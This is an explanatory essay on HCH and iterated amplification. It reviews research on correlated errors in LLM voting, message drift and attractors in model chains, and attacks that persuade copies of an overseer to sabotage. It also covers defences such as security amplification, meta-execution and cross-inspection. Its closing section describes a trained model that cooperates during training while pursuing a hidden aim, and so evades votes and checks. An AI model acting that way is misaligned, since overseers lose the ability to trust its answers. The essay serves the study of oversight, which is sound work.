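Agreement between samples didn't show which questions could safely be settled by a vote. Among the questions where the samples agreed most, the first model's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and the second's only 28.6%. Both models were weak and got most of the questions wrong, so these proportions would be higher for a strong model. But a copy of Hugh who sees three identical answers likewise can't tell whether the question was easy or fell in a blind spot.

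Reasoning before answering can leave fewer problems on which most of a model's answers are wrong, but make the remaining errors harder to outvote. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested models that can answer either directly or after writing out their reasoning, and drew eight answers to each of 1,171 problems in both modes. With reasoning on, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. But in all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to be identical. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, the chance rose from 38% to 51%.

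### Different models, similar mistakes

Replacing some of the copies with different people would make the errors less alike, but the result would no longer strictly be HCH. The equivalent for language models is a panel of models from different companies. Recent measurements suggest that such a panel provides much less independence than its size implies.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of accurate models with nothing obvious in common. If that trend continues, better models will make fewer mistakes, but they will have a larger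 fraction of those mistakes in common.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated errors affect a majority vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. If their errors had been independent, the majority should have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such pair.

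A standard formula from survey statistics converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. If the average correlation between the errors of n voters is ρ, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters, and this can never exceed 1/ρ. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten openly available models, which were worth 3.5.

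Some of the shared "errors" in Kohli's test may be reasonable readings, because Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, and deliberately included many pairs on which the annotators disagreed. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply the formula to repeated answers from one model, and stress that it describes how precisely the answers measure the model's accuracy, not whether a vote will be right. As samples are added, the vote converges on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right.

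Different models also make similar errors in forecasting, where answers can be checked against outcomes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. A tree of different people might therefore gain much more from voting than a tree of different models.

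### A million steps without an error

In the right conditions, however, voting with copies of a single model works very well. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied it to the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the researchers required every one to be correct.

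They gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers. Each call received the positions of the disks, the previous move and the strategy, and returned one move and the resulting positions, which went to the next call. The strategy has two rules. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. The researchers supplied both the method and the division into steps, so the experiment tested whether the model could carry them out.

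For every move they drew answers until one had three more votes than any other. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins a race to a lead of k with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

The model's error rate was on the order of 1 in 1,000. At exactly that rate, a run without voting would have almost no chance of reaching the end. Requiring the winning move to lead by two votes would leave about one wrong move in the whole run. Requiring a lead of three would reduce the chance of any wrong move to about 0.1%, and the actual run made no wrong moves.

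Voting took at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total. Most moves needed only three, so the extra votes on difficult moves added almost nothing to the total. The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and at this error rate a lead of four would be enough for a billion moves. The researchers estimated the costs beforehand from a sample of steps, and choosing GPT-4.1-mini saved them thousands of dollars over the other commercial models they considered.

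The result avoids von Neumann's error floor because an ordinary program counted the votes. In his model, the part that takes the majority can also fail, so no single output is more reliable than that part. If the counting is dependable and the right answer is the most common one, enough votes can make the error on a step arbitrarily small.

That condition nearly failed on some moves. Meyerson and colleagues found that the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would produce. They reduced the number by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, since both were signs that the model had gone wrong. One move still took 18 votes. In the sample answers, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and so moved disk 13 onto disk 2. But the wrong answers disagreed about where disk 13 ended up, so their votes were split between two candidates,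 which probably helped the right answer win.

In a smaller preliminary experiment, the model also chose how to divide the task. With voting on both the divisions and the answers, it multiplied five-digit numbers without error.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle on which the same kind of voting fails. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two rows of n pieces by sliding and jumping them. Solving it takes only 195 moves for n = 13, and the researchers again supplied the strategy. o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but from n = 12 it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. With voting on each move, it solved 76% of puzzles at n = 11, 16% at n = 12 and none at n = 13. GPT-5.2 solved none at n = 15 but 96% at n = 16, although the larger puzzle takes more moves. The number of steps mattered less than whether the puzzle contained a position that the model consistently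 misjudged.

Different models struggled with different positions, so a panel of different models might have helped. Pushkin and Abbé instead made the steps less isolated from each other. When the votes on a move were split, they had the model work out eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the one just before it, and took a vote among these longer attempts. A wrong move often led to a contradiction a few moves later, which gave the model a chance to correct it. This raised o4-mini's success at n = 13 from zero to 76%. A copy of Hugh who sees only his own step doesn't have that chance unless the copy above him thinks to ask what would happen next.

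## Drift in long chains of messages

A message can also become misleading without anyone making a clear mistake. Suppose the copy who estimates construction costs in the transit example writes that design A costs 200 million more "if the ground is as firm as the old surveys suggest". The copy above him, who is combining three answers, writes "probably about 200 million more", and the root reads "200 million more". Each summary is reasonable, but the root doesn't learn that the estimate depends on the ground. Voting gives little protection, because the copies will tend to leave out the same details.

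Messages may drift towards an attractor, a set of messages that the process tends to enter and then stay in, whether or not they are true. This would be more serious than drift in random directions.

### Questions going down, answers coming up

In the simplest kind of chain, each message depends only on the one before it. Mathematicians call this an iterated function, because the same rule is applied repeatedly to its own output. The first subquestions in HCH form such a chain. Until Hugh receives a reply, he differs from the other copies only in the question he was given, so that question alone determines what he asks first. His first subquestion determines what the copy below him asks first, and so on down the tree.

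A set of questions is an attractor if every question in it leads Hugh either to ask another question from the set or to ask nothing. A finite tree must eventually reach a copy who asks nothing, but a theme can persist until then. If a gloomy question about flooded tunnels leads Hugh to ask gloomy questions himself, the gloomy tone can continue to the bottom of the tree.

Answers don't form an iterated function, because Hugh writes each one after reading both the question from above and all the replies from below, and an early reply may change what he asks next. Even if all the replies came from some small set, his answers to some questions would probably fall outside it. For example, if he has to report a maintenance cost, he will probably report a number even if a copy below him wrote something sad.

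A looser definition suits answers better. A set of answers is a probable attractor if Hugh, after receiving one of them, is very likely to give an answer that is also in the set, given the questions he might plausibly have. Such a pattern may be temporary. If it has a 95% chance of surviving each level, it lasts 20 levels on average and has a 60% chance of surviving ten.

A pattern can last forever only if the chance of losing it at each level shrinks fast enough. If that chance is 1/4 at the first level, 1/16 at the second, 1/64 at the third and so on, the pattern has about a 69% chance of never disappearing. If the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it has a 1 in 100 chance of surviving 99 levels and is certain to disappear eventually. Attractors therefore matter most in trees much deeper than the few levels a pattern needs to form. They also matter more if there are a few large ones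 than if there are billions of tiny ones.

### Patterns that repair themselves

Christiano imagined a virus V, an answer that makes its reader repeat it exactly. V would be a poor attractor in practice, because Hugh shortens, paraphrases and misreads messages. If V works only in its exact wording, one small copying error stops it from spreading. A pattern lasts only if, when a message departs from it slightly, Hugh's ordinary reactions bring the next message closer to it again. The most likely attractors are therefore exaggerated versions of things people already do.

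A way of framing a problem could persist in this way. If Hugh describes the transit question as one about fairness between districts, the copies below him will think about districts, and their answers will make fairness seem even more central. If he had mentioned travel times instead, they might have found those just as important. A mood can spread through the tone of messages. An argument that everyone should be working on something else can spread if each reader thinks it too important to leave out. A conspiracy theory or a very funny joke might also spread, even though Hugh had resolved beforehand to pass on only what was relevant.

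These patterns can arise without anyone trying to persuade or selecting for persuasive messages. Some may help, since careful answers could encourage more careful answers. But patterns last because they suit human psychology, whether or not they are good reasoning, so they are likely to lower the quality of answers overall.

A person thinking alone can also stay stuck in one framing for years, but HCH may be worse for two reasons. Its copies have identical minds, so a framing that appeals to one will appeal to all, whereas in a normal discussion somebody may object. The copies also communicate through narrow messages, while a person who returns to a problem the next day still has their memories, doubts and half-formed ideas.

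A defender of HCH can reply that the setup can be changed to address both problems. A mixed group could take Hugh's place, and each turn could last weeks instead of 15 minutes. A copy can also build on earlier work and return unfinished thoughts. If someone asks him for the most useful thoughts on a problem after a million sessions, he can ask another copy for the most useful thoughts after 999,999 sessions, study them, and use his remaining time to improve them. HCH then resembles one person thinking for a very long time. Human researchers can also end up in attractors, so HCH should be compared with their work rather than with perfect reasoning.

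These changes would probably help, but even people in a mixed group share some habits. In the scheme with a million sessions, every idea also has to pass intact through a very long series of written notes.

### Chains of Bayesian learners

The best formal model of such a series comes from research on how languages change. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied a chain of learners who all start with the same prior, which is the probability they give each hypothesis before seeing any data. Each learner sees data from the previous learner, updates the prior using Bayes' rule, picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities, and produces data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, as the chain grows, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's prior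 probability, so the data at the start of the chain has no lasting effect.

For example, suppose there are two hypotheses, A and B, with prior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Each learner receives one observation from the previous learner. It points to the hypothesis that the previous learner holds 90% of the time and to the other one 10% of the time. After an observation that points to A, the probability of A is

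(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.973.

After an observation that points to B, it is

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.308.

If the previous learner believes A, the next one adopts A with probability 0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.308 ≈ 0.906. If the previous learner believes B, the probability is 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308 ≈ 0.374. In the long run, the share x of learners who believe A must satisfy

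x = 0.906x + 0.374(1 − x),

which gives x = 0.8, the same as the prior.

If B is true and the chain starts with a teacher who knows this, the first learner believes A with probability 0.37, the third with probability 0.68 and the tenth with probability 0.80, even though nobody in the chain reasons badly. Griffiths and Kalish explain that the original data is only a single piece of information, while the prior affects the result at every step.

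If learners instead always adopted the more probable hypothesis, each would believe whatever their one observation pointed to, and the long-run share for A would be 0.5. But if observations were wrong 25% of the time, an observation pointing to B would still leave A with a probability of 0.57, so every learner would adopt A. This would exaggerate the prior rather than reproduce it.

HCH differs from the model in ways that favour the truth. Learners in the chain know only what the previous learner produced, but Hugh can think about the question himself and check some of the answers he receives. Suppose that each learner also makes one observation of the world, which is wrong 10% of the time, and gives it the same weight as the observation from the previous learner. The prior still has a strong influence, but the long-run share of learners who believe A then depends on whether A or B is true.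 It rises from 80% to 94% if A is true, and falls to 43% if B is true.

Keeping the original evidence helps even more. If B is true, a learner with five direct observations adopts A 3% of the time, compared with 77% for the fifth learner in the original chain. In strong HCH, a pointer can give a distant copy access to the original data. The model therefore applies best to long chains of copies who see only each other's summaries and cannot check them.

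### Retelling by people and by language models

Researchers have studied chains of retellings since the 1930s, when Frederic Bartlett introduced the method. One person reads a text and retells it to a second, who retells it to a third. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) summarises the human research: retold stories become simpler and more alike, speakers express less uncertainty, claims lose their connection to their sources, and emotional content spreads especially well. These results support the idea that drift follows human habits, although people in such chains usually pass on a story rather than answer a question.

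Experiments with language models are easier to repeat many times. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps each, using six models and 20 initial texts. At each step, a model had to rephrase the text it received, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers measured how positive, toxic, difficult and long the texts were, and fitted a straight line that predicted each final score from the initial one:

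final = I + s × initial.

If s is between −1 and 1, repeatedly feeding the result back into this formula leads to the value I / (1 − s), which they treated as an attractor's position. They defined its strength as 1 − s, so a strength of 1 means the initial text makes no difference to the final score. This is a generous definition, and they found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. The differences in strength are more informative. Continuing a text produced the strongest attractors and rephrasing it produced the weakest. If the same is true of people, an open question about what makes a city fair will drift more than a request for a maintenance cost.

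A single step can also give the wrong impression of a long chain. When models repeatedly wrote new texts inspired by the previous ones, Mistral 7B's text was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but after nine steps Llama's was much less toxic than Mistral's. Testing one copy of Hugh may therefore be a poor way to predict how a tree of copies will behave.

Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked facts instead of style. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news article about library renovations, told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent, and ran 100 chains of 100 steps. On average, 8.8 of the 26 facts survived, and most of the loss occurred in the first 20 steps. Names and the main sum of money tended to last, while survey percentages, quotations and qualifications tended to disappear. In separate chains, texts that began with different levels of certainty converged on moderate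 confidence. Human readers found the final texts more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them, so a root might trust an answer more after the answer had lost its supporting evidence.

A guess that is later stated with moderate confidence has still been overstated. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) also examined expressed certainty under repeated rewriting and found that changes accumulated in a consistent direction, mostly toward overstatement, because models weakened claims at a nearly constant rate that was below 15% for four of the five models. No comparable experiment has isolated this effect in people.

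Models lose much less information when they are told to keep all of it. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had models pass task descriptions containing 12 facts each through six steps. A strong model preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in every message format tested, while a much smaller model preserved between 61% and 82%. Zeng attributes the heavy losses in some earlier experiments to steps that had to transform the content as well as pass it on. Copying is therefore a poor test of HCH, because Hugh has to transform what he receives by reading three replies and writing one.

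Accurate copying also preserves mistakes. In chains of the smaller model, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third step. Nothing else in the message contradicted the wrong name, and three steps later it was still present in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format.

### Handing over unfinished work

The scheme in which Hugh improves on the notes from earlier sessions closely resembles an experiment by Tessler and colleagues (2021), in which chains of eight people played unfamiliar video games. Each player had two lives and left a message for the next player. The chains improved almost as fast as individuals who had unlimited lives. Human messages can therefore carry accumulated knowledge, at least when each reader can test the advice by playing.

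*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) adapted this design for language models, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight lives and kept its full history. In another, eight agents each played one life and passed a note of at most 300 characters to the next. With all six models, the chain learned less. After eight lives, it had reached the level the single agent reached after about four.

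Most of the loss came from summarising summaries. When each writer could consult the records of all earlier lives, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest. The limit on length mattered less. The designers' own notes fitted within 300 characters, and with them the weakest model reached the goal in 95.8% of lives. A chain that passed on the complete record did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did no harm.

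Some rules became clear only after several lives. A writer who had seen one life and a short note couldn't work them out, and later writers no longer had the earlier observations they needed. Instructions to record evidence or keep a structured list of what was known made little difference. This suggests that Hugh would need pointers to the original records and enough time to read them, not just advice to write better notes.

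Liu found no loss in games that a model could learn within two lives, or in games that it couldn't learn at all. The loss was largest in games of intermediate difficulty for the model, so for stronger models it was largest in harder games. HCH is likely to have the same weakness on the questions people would use it for, which are just beyond what Hugh can work out in one session.

### Conversations that settle on a theme

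The most striking attractors appear when two copies of a language model talk without a task. Anthropic described a "spiritual bliss" attractor in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's behaviour and safety tests. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) says that more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with a very small vocabulary. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) notes that the instruction was minimal and open-ended. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns the other's warmth slightly more strongly. If so, repetition has exaggerated an ordinary habit, much as it would in the attractors that seem most likely for Hugh.

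Newer models differ in whether they reach this state. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual or symbolic phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

Other models settle on other themes. The blog post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes 30-turn conversations in which GPT-5.2 tended to design elaborate systems of rules. When the instructions forbade this, the conversation began normally but contained a branching decision system by turn 22, as would be expected of a self-repairing attractor. When the instructions also set climbing as the topic, the model kept to climbing but ended up analysing chains of failures in the same technical style.

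These conversations resemble HCH less than the note-passing games do, because the two copies have no question to answer, can see everything said so far, and continue until someone stops them. The follow-up dialogues in strong HCH are more like these conversations, but they still help answer a question from higher in the tree.

Ko and Geiping had two copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each, with one copy supporting a statement and the other opposing it. They represented each reply's content and style as a list of numbers, after removing differences due to topic. Each model's final replies formed a distinct cluster, even when the copies had no assigned sides. But the debates did not consistently push opinions to extremes, and some models became more neutral. A process can therefore settle into a recognisable style without reaching a particular conclusion.

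They also paired different models, which bears on the proposal to replace Hugh with a mixed group. On average, the two models' final replies were 23.6% closer together than the final replies they reached when each debated itself. The influence was often one-sided. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed relatively little, but its partners moved towards its habit of commenting on the conversation. GPT-4.1 nano changed the most. A mixed group may therefore replace its members' shared habits with those of its most influential member.

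## Manipulative messages and selection among answers

Messages can drift even if nobody prefers one to another. But Hugh also chooses what to include in his answers, and he tends to include what convinces him. Suppose a copy deep in the transit tree is asked how often a tunnel's pumps need replacing. He starts thinking about the city's future and, instead of a number, returns "Whoever asked the original question urgently needs to know that the city will be half empty in 30 years", followed by an argument. The copy above him finds the argument convincing and far more important than pumps, so he puts it at the top of his own answer, and the next copy may do the same.

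Each copy of Hugh who passes the claim on is trying to help, and would be right to do so if it were true. But copies will pass a false claim just as far up the tree if it convinces them. In a tree of billions of copies, many such claims will arise. When two of them reach the same copy, he may have room for only one, and he will keep the more convincing one. The claim that reaches the root may therefore be the most persuasive of a very large number, although no copy was searching for it.

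The same process can favour ordinary bad habits, such as people's tendency to leave out evidence against their own conclusions. A claim looks stronger without its counterevidence, so other copies are more likely to pass on that version than an honest one.

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano (2018) accepted that a group of well-meaning copies puts selection pressure on the patterns that spread through it, and that some of these patterns could come to work against the people the group is meant to help. He thought the problem could probably be solved, but said that the tools to analyse it were missing.

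### A toy model of spread

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Each copy asks b subquestions. He writes a harmful message of his own with probability p, and he includes a harmful message from below in his answer with probability s. There are bᵏ copies k levels below the root. A message from that level appears in the final answer only if k copies pass it on, counting the root himself. With n levels, the expected number of harmful messages in the final answer is

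p × [1 + bs + (bs)² + … + (bs)ⁿ].

The table uses b = 10 and p = one in ten million.

| Chance of passing it on (s) | bs | Expected number, 10 levels | Expected number, 20 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.0000011 | 0.0000021 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0002 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.2 | 12 million |

A tree with ten levels has about 11 billion copies, and about 1,100 of them write a harmful message. If each copy who receives one passes it on half the time, an average of 1.2 messages reach the final answer, with a 70% chance of at least one. If each copy passes it on only 5% of the time, the average falls to two in ten million, half of which comes from the one-in-ten-million chance that the root writes such a message himself.

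The threshold is bs = 1, because each extra level multiplies the number of possible authors by b and a message's chance of reaching the top by s. Extra levels add little danger below the threshold, but above it the deepest level is the main source of danger and contributes 80% of the 1.2 messages. To stay below the threshold with ten subquestions per copy, Hugh has to reject more than nine in ten harmful messages. With the 100 helpers in Ought's thought experiment, he would have to reject more than 99 in 100.

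The model treats each copy's decision as independent, which understates the risk because the copies are the same person, and a message that convinces one may convince them all. Suppose instead that 5% of harmful messages convince Hugh every time and the other 95% never do. The average chance that he passes a harmful message on is still 0.05, but the expected number of harmful messages in the final answer rises from 0.0000002 to 56.

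The model also doesn't let Hugh compare answers. Twelve million messages can't fit into one answer, so in a deep tree only some could be passed up, and those that were would be more persuasive than a typical message. But comparison can also help Hugh notice manipulation, because a prophecy about the city's future looks odd beside nine ordinary answers about costs.

Hugh could also pass on a startling claim only if he and two fresh copies all find it convincing. If their judgments were independent, s would fall from 0.5 to 0.125, and the expected number in the ten-level tree would fall from 1.2 to about four in a million. If the three always agree, it stays at 1.2. He could instead reject everything that doesn't answer his question, but then a copy who discovered that the tunnel would run through a pocket of gas couldn't warn anyone.

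### How a harmful message gets into the tree

Some harmful messages would begin by chance. Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he feels an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Several copies are very unlikely to feel this urge at the same time, so voting can deal with it. But voting doesn't stop what he calls an attack, a sequence of messages that makes a copy stop cooperating, because a clever argument that convinces one copy to sabotage the work will also convince ten copies who read it.

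The original question may contain an attack. Political manifestos have persuaded many people to abandon their old goals, so some texts of that length can do this. Even a short question could work, because it only has to make Hugh ask a subquestion whose answer continues the persuasion. A hostile outsider with a powerful search program might look for a question that seems harmless but leads a copy of Hugh several levels down to write the harmful argument himself.

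Hugh could also come across an attack in his own research. Suppose a copy of Hugh runs a theorem prover to look for unexpected consequences of a plan, and the program returns a proof that someone will simulate and torture many copies of him unless he gives a particular answer. If he can't find a flaw in the proof, he may give that answer. Nobody has yet found a convincing argument of this kind, but people have explored only a tiny part of the ideas HCH could reach. An automated search through possible texts would be riskier than human thought, because it could find texts no person would ever write.

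A text that brainwashes its reader, like the virus V, would be fragile and is unlikely to turn up without a search for it. This is a good reason to worry less about strange texts that arise by accident, but it is less reassuring about the hostile outsider and the automated search, since both do search. Such a text also needs to work only once if the copy who reads it then writes persuasive arguments in his own words.

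A rulebook would reduce these risks. It could forbid unrestricted automated searches and require Hugh to reply "I can't safely explore that" to any question about politics or about how to respond to threats. Broad rules work even if nobody knows which questions are dangerous. But HCH then can't help with moral and political questions, or with a real threat from a rival that needs a response before it is safe to think about. Rules also have limited force over a copy of Hugh who becomes convinced that following them would be a disaster, because by his own values he ought to break them.

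### Security amplification

Christiano's more general defence is security amplification, which combines copies into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. It assumes that questions have a measurable complexity. The group splits each question into less complex ones until it reaches questions too simple to split. If every attack on a single person is more complex than these simplest questions, the group can split any question complex enough to contain an attack before a copy has to handle it whole. An attack on the group must then be more complex than an attack on a person. A group made of such groups should be harder still to attack, and Christiano hopes that after enough rounds of this grouping no feasible attack will remain.

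To define complexity, he imagines picking questions at random in a variety of sensible ways. If μ(Q) is the probability of picking question Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

so the questions he is least likely to pick are the most complex. Half the time, he picks some other question first and then picks a subquestion that would come up in answering it. Many questions lead to "When did this happen?", for example, so he picks it often and its complexity is low.

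If each question has N subquestions, a subquestion is certain to be simpler than the original when the original has less than 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the questions that could have led to that subquestion. Someone who saw only the subquestion would then have little chance of guessing the original. With N = 16 the limit is 1/32, so the subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about the original, or the answers to five yes-or-no questions. "What does a kilometre of tunnel cost?" easily leaves out that much, but "What is wrong with the following argument?", with the whole argument attached, may not. Christiano was sure this was not the right definition and expected someone to find a better one.

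The simplest questions also have to be safe, and he thought people could test this. One person writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people would produce two million. By concentrating on suspicious questions, they might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as they would by choosing questions at random. That would be enough to test whether 100 million random questions include an attack. He felt fairly safe with 10⁸ questions and unsafe with 10³⁰, but did not know where between those numbers the danger would begin.

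Even secure copies can cause harm as a group. Suppose one copy writes a description of what the user wants, and another works out which behaviour is best according to that description. Each step seems innocent, but together the copies pursue an imperfect description of the user's wishes, including its mistakes. Christiano concludes that Hugh needs to understand this kind of failure in advance, as well as being sensible.

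### Meta-execution

Splitting a dangerous question gives little protection if the copy who splits it has to read it first. Christiano's meta-execution is meant to avoid this problem. In the version that Ought describes, Hugh receives only a pointer to a task and has to decide what a worker with that task should do next. When he opens the pointer, he finds "The question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3". Opening #2 shows another pointer, to the word's first letter, which is R. He can give each piece to a different copy. A tree of copies then chooses the single action that one copy would have chosen after reading the question.

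Suppose Hugh malfunctions whenever he reads a certain three-word phrase. With meta-execution, three copies of Hugh can each read one of the words and answer questions about it, so the copies together can work out what a sentence containing the phrase means, although none of them has seen the whole phrase. This works even if nobody knows which phrase is dangerous. An attacker would have to get the copies to write the phrase themselves, and the copies can make this harder by varying their wording at random.

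A misleading argument is harder to make safe, because somebody has to judge it. The copies could judge it abstractly, such as by asking whether conclusion #1 follows from premises #2 and #3, and other copies could review a description of their reasoning. But a false argument might survive every review. Hugh would accept the argument, then read a description of his reasoning and conclude that he was right, then read a description of that review and agree again. No number of extra rounds would protect the tree from such an argument, which would be a kind of fixed point.

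Christiano found it hard to think of a plausible example. He also wasn't sure that anyone could call an argument unreasonable if it survived so much scrutiny. He later decided that meta-execution can't provide security on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible.

### Short messages

Pointers protect Hugh only if he can't open too much at once. Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, distinguishes high-bandwidth from low-bandwidth oversight. A high-bandwidth overseer has 15 minutes to a day and reads as much as he can in that time. If an argument corrupts one such copy, that copy can send it to the others. A low-bandwidth overseer can read only messages from a fixed, finite set, including both questions from above and answers from below. Sets of 10⁸ to 10³⁰ messages correspond roughly to phrases of two to seven words from a vocabulary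 of 10,000. A manifesto doesn't fit in such a message, but the copy can still pass on a pointer to one without reading it.

If the set of possible messages is finite, someone could record Hugh's response to each one and replace him with the resulting table. Saunders argues that if you don't believe a system could do a task by consulting such a table many times, you shouldn't believe a low-bandwidth tree could do it either.

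With this kind of security, the tree loses much of what people know but can't explain. A bilingual person can translate a French sentence without being able to describe how. If no copy is allowed to see the whole sentence, the translation will be worse. After enough rounds, the copies may know no French and can only suggest a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss and calls the result an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common questions. He hopes that a large group of such overseers could still learn to use outside experts, including human translators, while allowing for the risk of trusting them. For him, the first key question is whether such a group could become arbitrarily capable or would get stuck.

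Saunders quotes one encouraging example from Christiano. In a game Christiano played three times, two debaters try to convince a judge about what an image shows. One might say that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background, and so on. If they end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel. Christiano believed an honest debater could win quite easily. If so, a tree could classify an image by working upwards from the pixels, although no copy would recognise the cat as people normally do.

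Saunders concludes that a low-bandwidth system doesn't really learn to reason from people, because people first have to work out how to reason in explicit steps, even about difficult philosophical questions, and the system then learns those steps. This removes much of the original appeal of HCH, which was to use Hugh's judgment without first having to explain it. Keeping messages short also doesn't make them correct, since an answer such as "40 million" is safe to read but may be wrong.

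### Inspection by other copies

In another of Christiano's schemes, the copies inspect each other's work by looking for the best argument that something is wrong with it, and then deciding whether the argument succeeds. They do this three times, and if at least two of the checks find a problem, the tree discards the answer and returns a blank. A vote works better here than on open questions, because "Is there a problem?" has only two answers.

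Suppose a piece of work goes wrong with probability ε, and a check takes k times as much work and so goes wrong with probability kε. At least two of three independent checks then fail with probability about 3(kε)². If ε is one in a million and k is 10, this is three in ten billion. The calculation applies to chance failures, but an attack that corrupts the original copy might also corrupt all three checkers. The checks add work to the tree in either case.

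Some failures may be invisible to every individual copy. Ought therefore suggests a command that turns the whole tree of questions and answers into data that the copies can examine. No copy could read all of it, so they would have to divide up the inspection. Ought acknowledges that this may be circular, because the copies would need to reason well about such a large record to repair the tree this way, and they may not be able to reason that well until the tree already works well.

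### Testing answers against the world

The defences so far all depend on Hugh's judgment at some point. If the copies also had a laboratory and could test many of their subquestions, a false claim would have to pass the tests as well as persuade them. Suppose tests at each level expose a fraction r of the false messages that Hugh would otherwise pass on. Then the threshold in the toy model becomes bs(1 − r) = 1. With b = 10 and s = 0.5, bs(1 − r) stays below 1 if the tests catch more than 80% of these messages. Accurate tests would also let true warnings through, which is a large advantage over general suspicion.

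But this calculation assumes that every false claim is equally easy to test. If some are harder to test than others, the claims that spread will increasingly be those that nobody can test, such as predictions about the distant future or opinions about what a city owes its poorer districts. Even well-meaning people tend to avoid tests that they expect their own answers to fail. When a prediction does fail, a copy may blame another copy's answer to one of the many subquestions.

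Experiments also fit awkwardly into the imagined tree, where every answer comes back immediately. A copy with 15 minutes can't wait for a year of passenger numbers. Ought adds that copies who act on the same part of the world can interfere with one another, and suggests letting only one copy access it at a time. If the copies couldn't run experiments, they would have to rely on what they already know about the world. This would give them a great deal of evidence, but they would need to spend much of their effort checking their conclusions against it.

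## What changes when a trained model replaces the copies

Every helper in the imagined tree is Hugh, with Hugh's knowledge, caution and blind spots. In iterated amplification, the helpers are copies of a model that has only learned to imitate the answers Hugh reaches with help. Training can therefore settle on answers that no tree of Hughs would give, even when HCH has only one solution.

Some of the differences are ordinary slips. The model occasionally writes 20 million where Hugh would write 200 million, and the next model learns from an answer that used the wrong figure. Other errors appear when a question is unlike the training data. Christiano and colleagues note that the training questions must cover both the questions people care about and every subquestion that comes up in answering them. They could arrange this for their test tasks, but for real tasks the designers would have to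 build such a collection. A model trained on questions about bus routes may answer badly when Hugh asks about groundwater, and its average score on the training questions won't show this.

A model may also acquire aims of its own. Training favours models whose answers match the target answers, whatever the reason, so a model that simply does the task may look the same during training as one that cooperates for now to do something else later. Votes and checks can catch many accidental errors because those are scattered. They may miss errors that serve an aim, because those may occur only where they matter to that aim, and every copy of the model may give the same wrong answer.

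### Losses that build up

Let p be the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Suppose that each round of training spoils a fraction b of the right answers, and that Hugh, working with copies of the model, repairs a fraction f of the wrong ones. After the round, the share is

p' = (1 − b)p + f(1 − p).

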